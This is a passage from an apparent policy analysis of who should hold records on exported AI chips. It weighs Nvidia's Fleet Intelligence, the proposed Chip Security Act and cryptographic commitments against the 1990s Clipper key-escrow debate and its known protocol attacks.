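This arrangement makes sense as a maintenance service, because Nvidia knows its chips better than anyone and its system is already running. The Clipper agents, by contrast, were still carrying floppy disks around months after the standard took effect. The arrangement is much weaker as a source of evidence, because an outside auditor would have no independent copy to check against if Nvidia's service wrongly passed a chip or someone inside the company altered an inventory.

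Nvidia also has a commercial stake in what the records show. They could show that its customers diverted its chips, and Nvidia loses sales when it acts on such a finding. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia is investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates smuggled chips, while the Justice Department conducts its own investigation. This doesn't show that Nvidia would hide or change a record, but a prosecutor, a rival or a defendant could reasonably ask how anyone would know if it did.

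Huang's prepared testimony for the 3 December hearing presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Press reports are mostly about the smuggling and Huang's conduct, with little on who should keep the data. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, touched on that issue in his opening statement when he asked whether companies could be entrusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents and records related to the affair. Such a demand makes it riskier to destroy evidence, but Nvidia still holds the evidence.

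### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department build its own registry. Senator Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would have given Commerce 180 days after passage to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. In June 2026 Representative Huizenga offered a longer and looser version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

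Huizenga's version would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or stock counts at the customer's site;
- periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, by an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable;
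- timing checks against a landmark server;
- any other method that gives significant confidence.

The amendment calls the company's confirmation an "attestation", although no chip signs it. An exporter might therefore comply through paperwork and visits without ever producing an electronic location record. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, makes the same point about the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, in which inspections were only one option and Commerce would choose among the options.

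The most important clause for custody, carried over from the 2025 bill, would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the chips, including the location and current end-user of each. The 2025 bill would have let Commerce demand the necessary information from companies with export licences. The 2026 version extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips, which would cover Nvidia, the computer makers and probably many data centres. Commerce could then connect sales records that no single company can connect today.

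Huizenga's amendment covers registry entries and location checks but largely leaves out telemetry and workload records. It would not apply to chips inside the United States. It also does not direct Commerce to require a device that disables chips outside an approved area, a kill switch, or any location mechanism that needs new hardware. The 2025 bill had told Commerce to study ways to verify workloads and to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips, but the amendment mentions neither.

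The amendment also contains very little on how Commerce should look after the record. The department would have to ask the public how companies should share information securely, and how the rules could work in countries that require data to stay within their borders. If it later developed stronger requirements, it would have to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity. But the amendment sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep an entry, and it does not require the department to use an outside holder or divide the record. By default, Commerce would hold the whole registry and also use it to bring cases.

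The bill's prospects improved during the second half of 2026. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported that an amendment would add it to the Senate's defence bill. By October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) had compared the defence bills passed by the full House and by the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 3 December, shortly before the hearing, Scott gave the last approval the chip measures needed. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that the measures had changed very little and that the final text could appear within days.

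Congress had not yet voted on the package at that point, although it has passed one every year for half a century. The June wording is a fair guide to what the law might contain, but the final wording could differ on the points that matter for custody. If the bill passed in December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce would have to report to Congress in about July 2027 and propose a rule in about September. The final rule would follow by the end of that year. A custody design would have the most influence before the final rule, while the department was still asking for comments.

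### What could go into escrow

People who propose "escrow for AI chips" can mean very different arrangements, depending on what the holders keep.

Escrow holders might keep a key that controls the chip itself. Ansari describes designs in which a chip slows down or stops unless it periodically receives a new digital licence signed by some authority. In one design, a GPU with an expired licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Several governments could share the signing key so that none of them could license a chip alone. Sharing the key would guard against misuse of this power, which Nvidia says today's chips do not have. A thief who obtained the whole key could license smuggled chips, and holders who refused to sign could shut down another country's data centres. Ansari rates remote disablement as technically requiring R&D and politically speculative, because many states would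 reject it.

The holders might instead each keep a share of a key that decrypts the records. The operator's servers would encrypt each record, and somebody would store the ciphertext. This option resembles Clipper most closely. It allows the holders to produce a record even if the operator refuses to help or has gone out of business. However, a thief who obtains the ciphertext and enough shares can read everything the key decrypts.

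Or they might keep only commitments. A commitment is a short value that fixes a record now without revealing it. The usual way to make one is with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed number of bits, often 256. Anyone can compute the hash of a given record, but nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. The operator computes

c = H(r, m)

where m is the record, r is a long random number and H is the hash function. It sends c to the holders and keeps m and r. If an investigator later asks for the record, the operator hands over m and r, the investigator computes the hash again, and a match with c shows that the operator has not changed the record since it sent c.

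The random number r is needed because chip records are easy to guess. Suppose the record gives one of two sites. Without r, anyone who stole c could hash both possible records and see which one matched. With a secret r of 256 bits, the thief would have to try up to 2^256 values for each site, which is too many to search. Ansari's training snapshots use a similar idea, in which a trusted server would receive only the fingerprints of a model's weights.

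| In escrow | What the holders can do | What a thief gains | If the operator refuses to help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key to the chip | Allow or stop its operation | Power to license chips | The holders can still act |
| Key to encrypted records | Read the records | Every record the key opens, if the thief also has the ciphertext | The holders can still read them |
| Commitments | Check a record that the operator produces | Almost nothing | The holders cannot recover the record |

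Commitments are by far the safest to store, but they depend on the operator eventually opening them. The law can punish an operator that refuses, and a missing record is itself suspicious, but neither helps much if the operator has already shipped the chips to China and closed its office. An operator can also commit to a false record, and the commitment will still be valid.

A scheme can combine these. An operator might encrypt its location checks so that the holders could always recover them, but provide only commitments to its telemetry. That would suit an agency that needs locations often but needs telemetry only when it suspects something.

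### A case with 20,000 chips

To compare these choices, suppose a specialist cloud company based in Singapore owns 20,000 Nvidia chips, with 12,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Malaysia and 8,000 Hopper chips at a site in Thailand. Nvidia requires it to run Fleet Intelligence, which can monitor all the chips but can attest only those in Malaysia. About 40 customers rent time on the company's chips. One has rented 5,000 of the Malaysian chips for 90 days to train a model, a total of 10.8 million chip-hours.

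The registry for this mid-sized operator has 20,000 entries, and few of them change in a given month. One location check per chip per day adds 7.3 million records a year. If the agent takes 20 measurements from each chip every minute, telemetry adds 576 million values a day. Commitments would take up far less space, since one 32-byte commitment per chip comes to 640 kilobytes a day.

Suppose BIS receives two tips. One informant claims that the operator sent 500 of the Thai chips to China in March. To check this, BIS needs 500 registry entries and the 15,500 location checks made on those chips in March, 16,000 records in all. It doesn't need to know who the customers are or how busy the Malaysian site was. Another informant claims that the customer with the 5,000 chips is a front for a company headquartered in China. To check this, BIS needs the ownership checks on that customer and the record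 of how much computing power it rented, but no location data. If BIS could check either claim only by getting a key to all the records, it would also learn the names of 39 other customers and, from the telemetry, roughly when each was training a model.

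## Testing whether the case against exceptional access applies to chip records

Security researchers have argued for three decades that exceptional access makes a system less safe for all its users. They were writing about telephone calls, messages and locked phones, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to a record of which chips are in a Malaysian data centre. Their argument depends on premises about what governments want, how encryption works and how many people take part, and several of those premises do not hold for chip records.

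How far the critics' case applies also depends heavily on what the holders keep. It applies almost in full to a key that controls the chip, and in large part to a key that decrypts stored records. It applies little to commitments, because these leave the records with the operator.

### The argument and its premises

The National Research Council made the most cautious version of the case in 1996. Few people encrypted their calls or files at the time, so a telephone that encrypted calls with an escrowed key was safer than an ordinary one. But it was less safe than the same telephone without escrow, because escrow gives a thief a second way to reach the data.

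As an invented example, suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of a break-in that exposes its keys, and its escrow agent has a 1 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one such break-in is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or 2.98 per cent. If two agents each hold one component of the key instead, a thief has to break into both. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, and the total falls to about 2.01 per cent. Splitting the key removes most of the added risk, but it removes less if the two agents' risks are not independent.

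The Council reached the same conclusion without doing the arithmetic. It added that a well-funded escrow agent might guard keys better than their owner, in which case the extra risk would be negligible. Escrow also protects people who lose their own keys, so the Council thought users should weigh that risk against the risk of escrow for themselves.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, were more pessimistic. These eleven cryptographers and security specialists set aside individual designs and asked what any system would need in order to satisfy the governments' stated requirements. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

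1. Governments want the plaintext of almost all encrypted messages and files, within two hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge.
2. A system can provide this only if it has a route to the plaintext that the user does not control, and a secret key (or a collection of them) that stays both safe and quickly available for years.
3. Thieves, corrupt insiders and careless officials can misuse that route, and nobody knows how to build one securely for so many users and agencies.
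4. Encryption with built-in access will therefore be less secure and more expensive than encryption without it.

They said this was true whether or not the agents split the keys, and whether the agents released keys or decrypted the data themselves. But most of the difficulty comes from how much governments wanted. They accepted that a business may sensibly keep spare keys to its stored files. A supervisor who knows the staff can judge whether a request is genuine, nobody needs the file within two hours, and there is no reason to hide the recovery from the employee. A government that wanted one file by next week, and was willing to tell the owner, would be asking for something much closer to this kind of business recovery.

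By 2015 the FBI's director and the British prime minister were calling for access again. Abelson and colleagues complained that neither government had specified what it wanted, so they worked through two likely cases, a global messaging service and a locked smartphone. They also doubted the need for access, because police surveillance had become more effective since 1992, when the FBI warned that encryption could make most wiretaps useless within three years. They advised legislators to reject any proposal without a concrete technical design.

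The report's analysis also covers systems that give a government direct access to plaintext. A registry that stored its entries unencrypted and gave BIS a login would therefore still face some of the report's objections, even without an escrowed key.

### Forward secrecy and forged records

In an older way of encrypting messages, the sender's computer picks a session key, encrypts the message with it, and encrypts the session key with the recipient's long-term public key. Only the recipient's private key can recover the session key. Escrow is easy to add because the computer can also encrypt the session key for an escrow agent. But an eavesdropper can record a recipient's messages for years, then steal one private key and read them all.

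Forward secrecy prevents an intruder who steals a computer's long-term keys from decrypting earlier messages. The two computers in a conversation agree on a new key for each session, use their long-term keys only to prove their identities, and erase the session key afterwards. If an intruder breaks in on 1 June and the victim discovers it on 8 June, the intruder can read that week's messages but none from May. A government could read the May messages only if somebody had kept a means of decrypting them. Abelson and colleagues therefore said in 2015 that every known method of third-party escrow was incompatible with forward secrecy.

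A related objection to exceptional access, which gets less attention, is that it can make forgery possible. Modern systems often use a single key both to encrypt a message and to show that nobody has altered it, which is called authenticated encryption. Anyone who obtains such a key from escrow can forge messages that look genuine as well as read real ones.

Forgery would be a serious problem for chip records because they are meant to serve as evidence. If BIS could use the same key to read and write location checks, an accused smuggler could plausibly claim that the agency had forged the record. The chip or the operator can address this by signing each record with a separate key that nobody escrows. The 1997 paper supports this separation. It found no legitimate reason to recover a signature key, since an owner who loses one can get another.

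### Complexity, targets and governments

Every new feature can interact with existing ones in unforeseen ways. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues expected that hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to build and test access features, far more than the number of telephone companies that already supported wiretaps. Police would use the features secretly, so outsiders would have few chances to notice a fault. When the National Security Agency examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretap laws, it found security problems in every one that manufacturers had submitted.

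Handling a request is complicated too. According to the 1997 paper, an escrow agent would have to identify the officer, check the court order, match it to the right user and data, confirm the dates, recover the key, put the result in the required format, send it securely and log everything. Requests could come from more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, and US rules allowed two hours for an answer, which would leave an agent little time to resolve any doubts.

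The critics also cited flaws in earlier schemes, including Clipper. In a 2015 technical report, Abelson and colleagues said that all the openly proposed escrow systems of the 1990s had major flaws that an attacker could exploit. In the journal version, published later that year, they limited the claim to the systems they knew of. The narrower claim is still strong evidence about early designs, but it cannot show that a simpler design would fail.

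Another objection to exceptional access is that it creates concentrated targets, because a key that opens a large amount of data is worth a great deal of effort to steal. The National Research Council had noted that a few well-protected agents would each make a "big, fat target", while many small agents would each hold less but might be easier to rob. Abelson and colleagues added that engineers would normally keep such a valuable key offline or split it among several people, but that police demands for rapid access made both impractical.

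The critics thought that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. They asked whether a British developer whose messaging service had users in China would have to give the Chinese police access. They also asked whether encrypted data sent between the United States and China would need keys in escrow with both governments, and whether either could trust the other's agent. Software cannot reliably determine which government should receive a key, because users can disguise where they are. The critics left these questions open, and a better cipher would not resolve them.

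### Attacks on access systems

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Vodafone Greece ran the network on an Ericsson switch. The company had not bought the switch's wiretapping features, but a 2003 upgrade installed them anyway, without the auditing tools that would have revealed their use. The intruders switched the features on, and nobody noticed until some text messages were not delivered. The case directly supports critics of exceptional access, because the intruders used a lawful-access feature to compromise live calls. Abelson and colleagues reported in 2015 that investigators understood the method but still did not know who was responsible.

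The critics also cited abuse by insiders at Telecom Italia, who apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and politicians. The motive seems to have been money, and perhaps blackmail. In a separate case, Chinese hackers broke into a Google database that listed the targets of government surveillance, presumably to learn which Chinese agents the Americans were watching. The database was valuable because it showed whom investigators suspected.

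The case of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, is harder to classify. In December 2015 the company disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code into its NetScreen firewall software. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the incident in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. The firewalls used a random-number generator called Dual EC, whose output depends on two published constants. Someone who knows the secret mathematical relation between them can observe some of the output and predict the rest, including the encryption keys. In 2012 an intruder replaced one of Juniper's constants, which allowed whoever chose the new one to decrypt traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

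Many cryptographers suspect that the National Security Agency designed Dual EC as a backdoor, but nobody has publicly proved that anyone held the secret relation for Juniper's original constant, or whose traffic the intruder read. Juniper's firewalls were not an official exceptional access system, so the case is weaker evidence against escrow than people sometimes suggest. It does show that an intruder may be able to take over a product's hidden way in by making a very small change.

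In 2024 hackers whom the US government linked to China broke into several American telephone companies. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles federal civilian computer security, reported in a *Joint Statement* that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The agencies did not explain how the hackers reached the information police had requested, so it remains unproven that they broke in through the wiretap systems rather than finding those systems once inside. CISA later advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

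These cases show that capable attackers look for access systems and sometimes compromise them. We don't know how often this happens, because nobody has counted the access systems that escaped attack. The public cases also mainly involve telephone networks and a firewall maker, and in none of them did anyone steal keys from an escrow agent. The National Research Council said that only operating experience would show how serious the risks of escrow were, and governments have gained very little experience with large escrow systems since then.

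### Replies from people who wanted some access

Most later proposals tried to avoid the critics' objections by asking for more limited access. *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2018) laid the groundwork by giving decision makers eight questions to ask of any proposal, though it took no position on whether governments should require access. The questions covered how well the proposal would work, how it would affect security, privacy and commerce, what it would cost, how it fitted existing law, how other countries would respond and who would oversee it. The critics' 2015 report had ended with a longer list on similar subjects. Neither list settles the dispute, but both require a specific design, and a proposal to put "chip data" in escrow is too vague to meet that requirement.

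Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made a more definite proposal in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018). They accepted that governments could not expect access in every case, should not have unlimited access to users' data, and should not fundamentally change the trust between a provider and its users. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add a police officer to a suspect's encrypted conversation. The messages would remain encrypted, and nobody would need to escrow a key.

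Forty-seven companies, campaign groups and security experts replied in a 2019 open letter, pointing out that the company would have to suppress the notice that normally tells users when someone has joined. Users could then no longer rely on the service to tell them who was in the conversation, which would violate Levy and Robinson's own principle about trust. The chip equivalent would be a telemetry service that sent an operator's data to BIS as well as Nvidia without telling the operator, who would have a legitimate complaint even if no encryption failed.

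The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Encryption Working Group (2019) narrowed the request further in *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward*. Its members included former FBI and NSA officials, as well as Susan Landau, one of the 2015 critics. The group saw no promising approach for messages in transit. It thought data stored on phones in police custody was a better subject for discussion, provided that the method for opening one phone could not open others or be adapted for mass surveillance.

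The critics had already explained in 2015 why exceptional access would be difficult even for locked phones. A manufacturer would have to recognise genuine requests from thousands of police forces, make sure that each force really had the phone, and protect the unlocking keys for years. These objections are strong against a worldwide system for phones, but weaker where a few known agencies ask for records from a regulated industry. Abelson and colleagues themselves acknowledged that companies' escrow of their own stored data worked "tolerably well", at least in a reasonably regulated industry within one jurisdiction. AI data centres come close to being a reasonably regulated industry, but they are clearly spread across more than one jurisdiction.

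### Britain and the European Union since 2025

British officials moved from principles to a legal order in January 2025, when, according to press reports, the Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a company that receives such a notice to maintain a means of providing data, and forbids it to reveal that it has received one. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups so that Apple cannot read them. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that February and challenged the order.

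The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the public could know the basic details. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued another notice, limited to British users' data. The order and its narrower replacement illustrate the jurisdiction objection, because one country's demand threatened the data of people elsewhere and drew in a foreign government.

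The European Commission chose to study the problem first. In its *Roadmap for Lawful and Effective Access to Data for Law Enforcement* (2025), it promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026, which would look for ways to give police access without weakening cybersecurity or fundamental rights. In a separate dispute over child sexual abuse material, EU governments agreed in November 2025 on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning of private messages but let companies keep scanning voluntarily.

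Scanning matters here because it can leave encryption intact. Software on a phone checks messages for targeted material before they are encrypted and reports any matches. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), many of the same critics objected that whoever controls such software can change what it looks for, and that it gives attackers something new to exploit. A compulsory reporting program on a data centre's servers is more like scanning than like Clipper. Operators can read the published code of Nvidia's program, but they would also have to check every update.

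### Whether access weakens anyone's encryption

A reporting duty need not affect encryption. When the Singapore company with 20,000 chips reports that 8,000 of them are in Thailand, its customers' data and models stay as well encrypted as before. A false or leaked report could do harm, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to read a customer's work. The objection that exceptional access opens a second route to protected plaintext therefore doesn't apply to a simple registry.

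Whether the case applies to a key that decrypts stored chip records depends on what escrow is compared with. The critics compared escrowed encryption with the same encryption without escrow, because without escrow people could have conversations that no third party could read. For chip records, the likely alternative is that Nvidia or the Commerce Department keeps them in readable form. Encrypting the records and splitting the key would be better than that, but worse than leaving the records with the operator or never collecting them.

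A key that controls the chip is much more dangerous. The chip would have to obey instructions signed by somebody other than its owner, so a flaw in the code that checks those instructions could give an attacker control of the chip. If the key could authorise new firmware as well as renew licences, its holder might be able to undo the protections on a customer's model while the chip was working on it. Keeping the function switched off until it was needed would not be a reliable safeguard, since the intruders at Vodafone Greece used features that the company had never bought.

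Another difference is that investigators can often access chip records with the operator's knowledge. The 1997 paper called the key's owner the first line of defence against misuse, and secret access removes that defence. Commitments preserve it because the investigator has to ask the operator for the record. With an escrowed key, the key holders could notify the operator of routine releases and delay the notice only where it might help a smuggler move the chips. A scheme that kept every release secret would lose this defence and be much closer to Clipper.

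### Deletion in place of forward secrecy

Chip records can't use forward secrecy quite the way messaging services do, because investigators need old records. A message has served its purpose once the recipient reads it, but a location check from March may become important only when an informant calls in September. Writing about police access in 2015, Abelson and colleagues noted that if investigators need to look back one year, a year's data is at risk.

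The nearest equivalent is to delete on a schedule. Deleting the records themselves is not enough, because a thief may have copied the ciphertext long before stealing the key. The holders would have to destroy keys as well. They could do it like this:

1. At the start of each quarter, the holders create a new public key and its matching private key.
2. The operator encrypts that quarter's records with fresh keys, and encrypts those keys with the holders' public key.
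3. The holders keep the private key until the newest record from that quarter is a year old, then destroy every copy of it.

After that, anyone who had copied the ciphertext could not read it, even if they robbed all the holders. At any time the holders would have up to five private keys, which could open between 12 and 15 months of records. For the Singapore company, with one location check per chip per day, that is about 7.3 to 9.1 million checks. If the holders kept five years of records instead, a theft could expose about 36.5 million checks.

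Destroying escrow keys early conflicts with the need to keep records available. US export regulations generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years, and an investigator would want location data for at least as long. The key holders could still destroy their keys after a year if the operator kept its own copies of the records for five, along with cryptographic commitments that would reveal any later changes. An investigation into older events would then depend on the operator's cooperation.

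Even with a good schedule, deletion gives the operator less assurance than forward secrecy gives someone sending a message. People who send messages rely on their own devices to erase the session key, while the operator has to trust the key holders to erase every copy, including backups. No mathematical test can show that a holder kept no copy. Commitments avoid this problem because they contain no key that could open an old record.

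A key that controls a chip cannot follow the same schedule, because it has to work for as long as the chip does. The holders could replace it, but they would need a secure way to update the trusted key on every chip, and that update mechanism would be another target for attackers.

### Scale

An escrow system for AI chip records would probably be much smaller than the systems that critics of exceptional access analysed. In 1997, they expected 100 million internet users by 2000, thousands of encryption products and escrow agents, tens of thousands of police agencies worldwide and hundreds of billions of session keys. The smartphones and messaging services they considered in 2015 have billions of users. AI chips number in the millions, a few companies design most of them, and the likely requesters are export-control agencies and perhaps some safety regulators.

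The number of keys would still be large, though manageable. If the Singapore company used a different key for each chip's records each day, it would create 7.3 million keys a year. A million chips would need 365 million keys a year, and the hundreds of billions of session keys forecast in 1997 are several hundred times that number. Using fewer keys would be simpler, but each key would expose more records. If the company used one key per site per day and BIS wanted the March records of 500 chips in Thailand, the 31 keys it needed would open 248,000 location checks, of which only 15,500 would be relevant.

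So the claim that nobody knows how to run such a system is much weaker here. An escrow agent could know every authorised requester by name and could telephone to confirm an unusual request. Complexity would still be a risk, because the system would have to work across several generations of chip, many computer makers and data centres with different software, and because a few million chips held by a few operators can be worth more to an attacker than the same number of phones.

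Chip controls may also be harder than encryption rules to evade by switching products. Abelson and colleagues warned in 2015 that American criminals could buy encryption software without exceptional access from Russia. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a smuggler cannot easily find another supplier of chips as good as Nvidia's. An operator that wants to cheat is more likely to keep the same chips and falsify the chips' reports.

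### The target that remains

A store of chip records would attract attackers, and encrypting it would only make the key the target instead. Critics of exceptional access cited the US Office of Personnel Management, which held sensitive data for many federal agencies on insecure systems. When attackers broke in, all those agencies were harmed. A single registry for every operator would likewise expose them all to one breach, whether Nvidia or the Commerce Department ran it.

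Chip records could differ in how quickly they are needed. The critics thought that the demand for rapid access ruled out offline storage and split keys. An agency investigating whether 500 chips left Thailand in March can usually wait two days for several holders to approve its request, so split custody is practical for investigations. Split custody does not help if BIS wants to read every location check as it arrives, because the holders would have to automate their approval, and anyone who took over the system that sends the requests could then collect everything. Routine monitoring would be safer if BIS received only the result it needed, such as a list of chips that had failed to respond.

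The requests need protection as well as the records. A smuggler could learn whom BIS suspected from a log of the operators it had asked about, much as Chinese intelligence did from the Google database. If everyone can download the commitments, an investigator can check a record without telling the holder which one, which avoids creating such a log. But publishing one commitment per chip would reveal how many chips an operator has, so each operator should combine its chips' commitments into a single value.

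A thief who stole a key that controls chips might stop legitimate chips in the middle of a training run, which would be worse than reading records. Splitting the key would make it harder to steal, but the damage from a successful theft could extend to every chip that accepts the key.

### More than one government

The objection about jurisdiction applies to chip records almost unchanged. The company in the example is based in Singapore, has sites in Malaysia and Thailand, and uses chips subject to American export rules, so four governments have some claim to its records, even without counting those of its customers' countries. If the United States may open the Malaysian records, Malaysia can reasonably ask for the same power. An agreement among a few dozen governments would be easier to reach than one covering every messaging service in the world, but the United States and China would still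 be the hardest pair to bring into agreement.

The British order to Apple raises the further danger of secret demands. If a vendor can read the records, any government with power over the vendor may be able to order it to hand them over and forbid it to tell the operator. Splitting a key among holders in different countries would make such an order much less useful. If holders kept only commitments to the records, they would have nothing readable to surrender. BIS would have to ask the operator for the records. The operator's own government might forbid the transfer, but that would be an ordinary dispute about evidence held abroad.

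Sharing authority over a control key would not settle who should have access, and more is at stake than with a key that only reads records, because a control key can switch off computers. A state without a share would depend on the goodwill of those that had one. Governments that disagree about who may read records are unlikely to agree on who may use a control key.

| Argument | Premise | Key to the chip | Key to encrypted records | Commitments |
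| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access weakens security | It creates a second route to something that was protected | Holds | Holds against leaving records with the operator; fails against a readable central store | Fails |
| Access removes the user's oversight | It has to be secret | Holds if the chip can receive commands unnoticed | Holds only if releases are secret | Fails; the operator must open the record |
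| Access defeats forward secrecy | Someone must keep a long-lived key | Holds for the life of the chip | Partly holds; deletion limits the loss | Fails |
| The system is too complex | It has vast numbers of users, products and requesters | Partly holds; fewer parties, but risky changes to the chip | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Keys and records attract thieves | One theft exposes a great deal | Holds, with the worst consequences | Holds; splitting the key reduces the risk | Mostly fails; each operator still has its own records to protect |
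| Speed rules out split keys | Requesters need access within hours | Depends on how often licences need renewal | Fails for most investigations; holds for live monitoring | Does not apply |
| Governments will make rival demands | No holder is acceptable to all of them | Holds | Holds | Partly holds; they may still disagree over access to the operator's records |
| Offenders will switch products | Uncontrolled substitutes are easy to get | Mostly fails for the best chips | Mostly fails, but operators can falsify records | Mostly fails, but operators can commit to false records |

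## Making sure the device reports the truth

An operator can defeat the scheme by sending the holders false records, no matter how well they guard what they receive. Clipper had the same weakness. Its escrow agents kept the unit keys in double-locked safes, but the police could use a key only if the suspect's device had also sent a genuine LEAF, and the suspect could send a random number instead.

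### A checksum short enough to guess

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) examined how an escrowed device stopped its owner from using the cipher without sending a valid LEAF. Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, later said that the NSA gave him a prototype encryption card for computers and agreed that he could publish his results.

The receiving device did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check a LEAF only by its 16-bit checksum. The checksum had 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The sender's own card could run the same test, which meant a dishonest sender could agree on a session key as usual, feed random strings to the card until it accepted one, and transmit that string in place of the real LEAF.

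Each trial took about 38 milliseconds, so an average search took 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Several cards could share the work. At the same speed, longer checksums would have given these averages:

| Checksum | Average number of trials | One card | 60 cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 42 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 5.2 years | 1 month |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 22 billion years | 370 million years |

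A false LEAF defeated the escrow while encryption kept working normally. Police who opened the LEAF with the family key would have found a random serial number and a useless session key. There were more than four billion possible serial numbers and only 17,000 chips in escrow in March 1994, so the number would almost certainly have matched no chip. But the police would have discovered this only after getting a court order and intercepting the call. The attack did not expose anyone else's traffic or let the sender forge signed messages.

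A 42-minute wait made the attack impractical for telephone calls, because the caller could not predict the session key to start the search early. The delay mattered much less for email, fax and stored files. Blaze built a file-encryption program that used false LEAFs, and apart from the delay it worked just like one that used genuine LEAFs. He expected people could install such software with little or no skill.

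Each fix had a drawback. A 64-bit checksum would not fit in the 128-bit LEAF without redesigning the chips and the products that used them. Blaze suggested making a 32-bit checksum by taking 16 bits from the encrypted session key. The police would then have had to find the missing bits by trial, which would have taken a few seconds. If each check took two seconds, a forger's search for a LEAF that passed would take about 50 times as long, but honest users would also wait longer to connect. A device could instead shut down after too many invalid LEAFs, but then anyone who could inject noise into the line could disable it.

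The government replied on 2 June 1994 with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which stressed that users' privacy was unaffected and that the delay ruled out most telephone use. It gave the delay as 28 minutes, the figure in Blaze's May draft. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it easier to use a device without escrow, or to encrypt the call a second time. This was true, but in saying so the government conceded that escrow worked mainly against people who weren't trying to evade it.

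In an accompanying technical note, NIST (1994) said that the designers had fully understood such attacks. They had wanted a 32-bit identifier so that several manufacturers could make chips. Industry had at first opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the LEAF could block a call, and accepted one only if the LEAF stayed at 128 bits. That left 16 bits for the checksum. The choice was defensible for a telephone, but the card Blaze tested was for computers. The NSA had to add safeguards to the production version.

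### Genuine LEAFs on the wrong messages

A longer checksum would not have been enough. *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (Frankel and Yung, 1995) described two attacks that used genuine LEAFs, which would pass a checksum of any length.

Frankel and Yung gave two Clipper chips the same session key in an experiment. The second chip accepted the first chip's LEAF and could then encrypt its own message to send with it. A wiretapper would have attributed that message to the first chip. The escrow agents might then have released an innocent person's key, and a criminal could have used the LEAF as a false alibi. Frankel and Yung imagined a criminal gang running a pay-per-call telephone line to collect LEAFs from its callers. The attack was harder when both telephones contributed to the session key, as AT&T's did.

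Their other attack needed two cooperating users, who made their LEAFs with one key and encrypted their conversation with another. The LEAFs contained the right serial numbers and a correct checksum, but when the police decrypted the conversation with the session key they recovered, they got only noise. Shutting down devices after repeated failures would not have stopped this attack, because these LEAFs always passed the test.

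Frankel and Yung proposed making the session key depend on both devices' identities so that nobody could reuse someone else's LEAF. Stopping two cooperating parties would have required the chip to authenticate the messages themselves, which was costly.

In all these attacks, the checksum could show that a LEAF had the right form, but not that it contained the key to the conversation. The user controlled the device and gained from cheating. The police took no part in the call and could not object when the false LEAF arrived.

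Chip records would have the same problem. An operator that has moved chips illegally benefits from misreporting them, and it controls the servers that send the reports. The escrow holder cannot tell encrypted location checks from random bits without decrypting them, and a commitment to a false record is as valid as a commitment to a true one. Worthless records could accumulate for a year before an informant's tip gave anyone a reason to open them.

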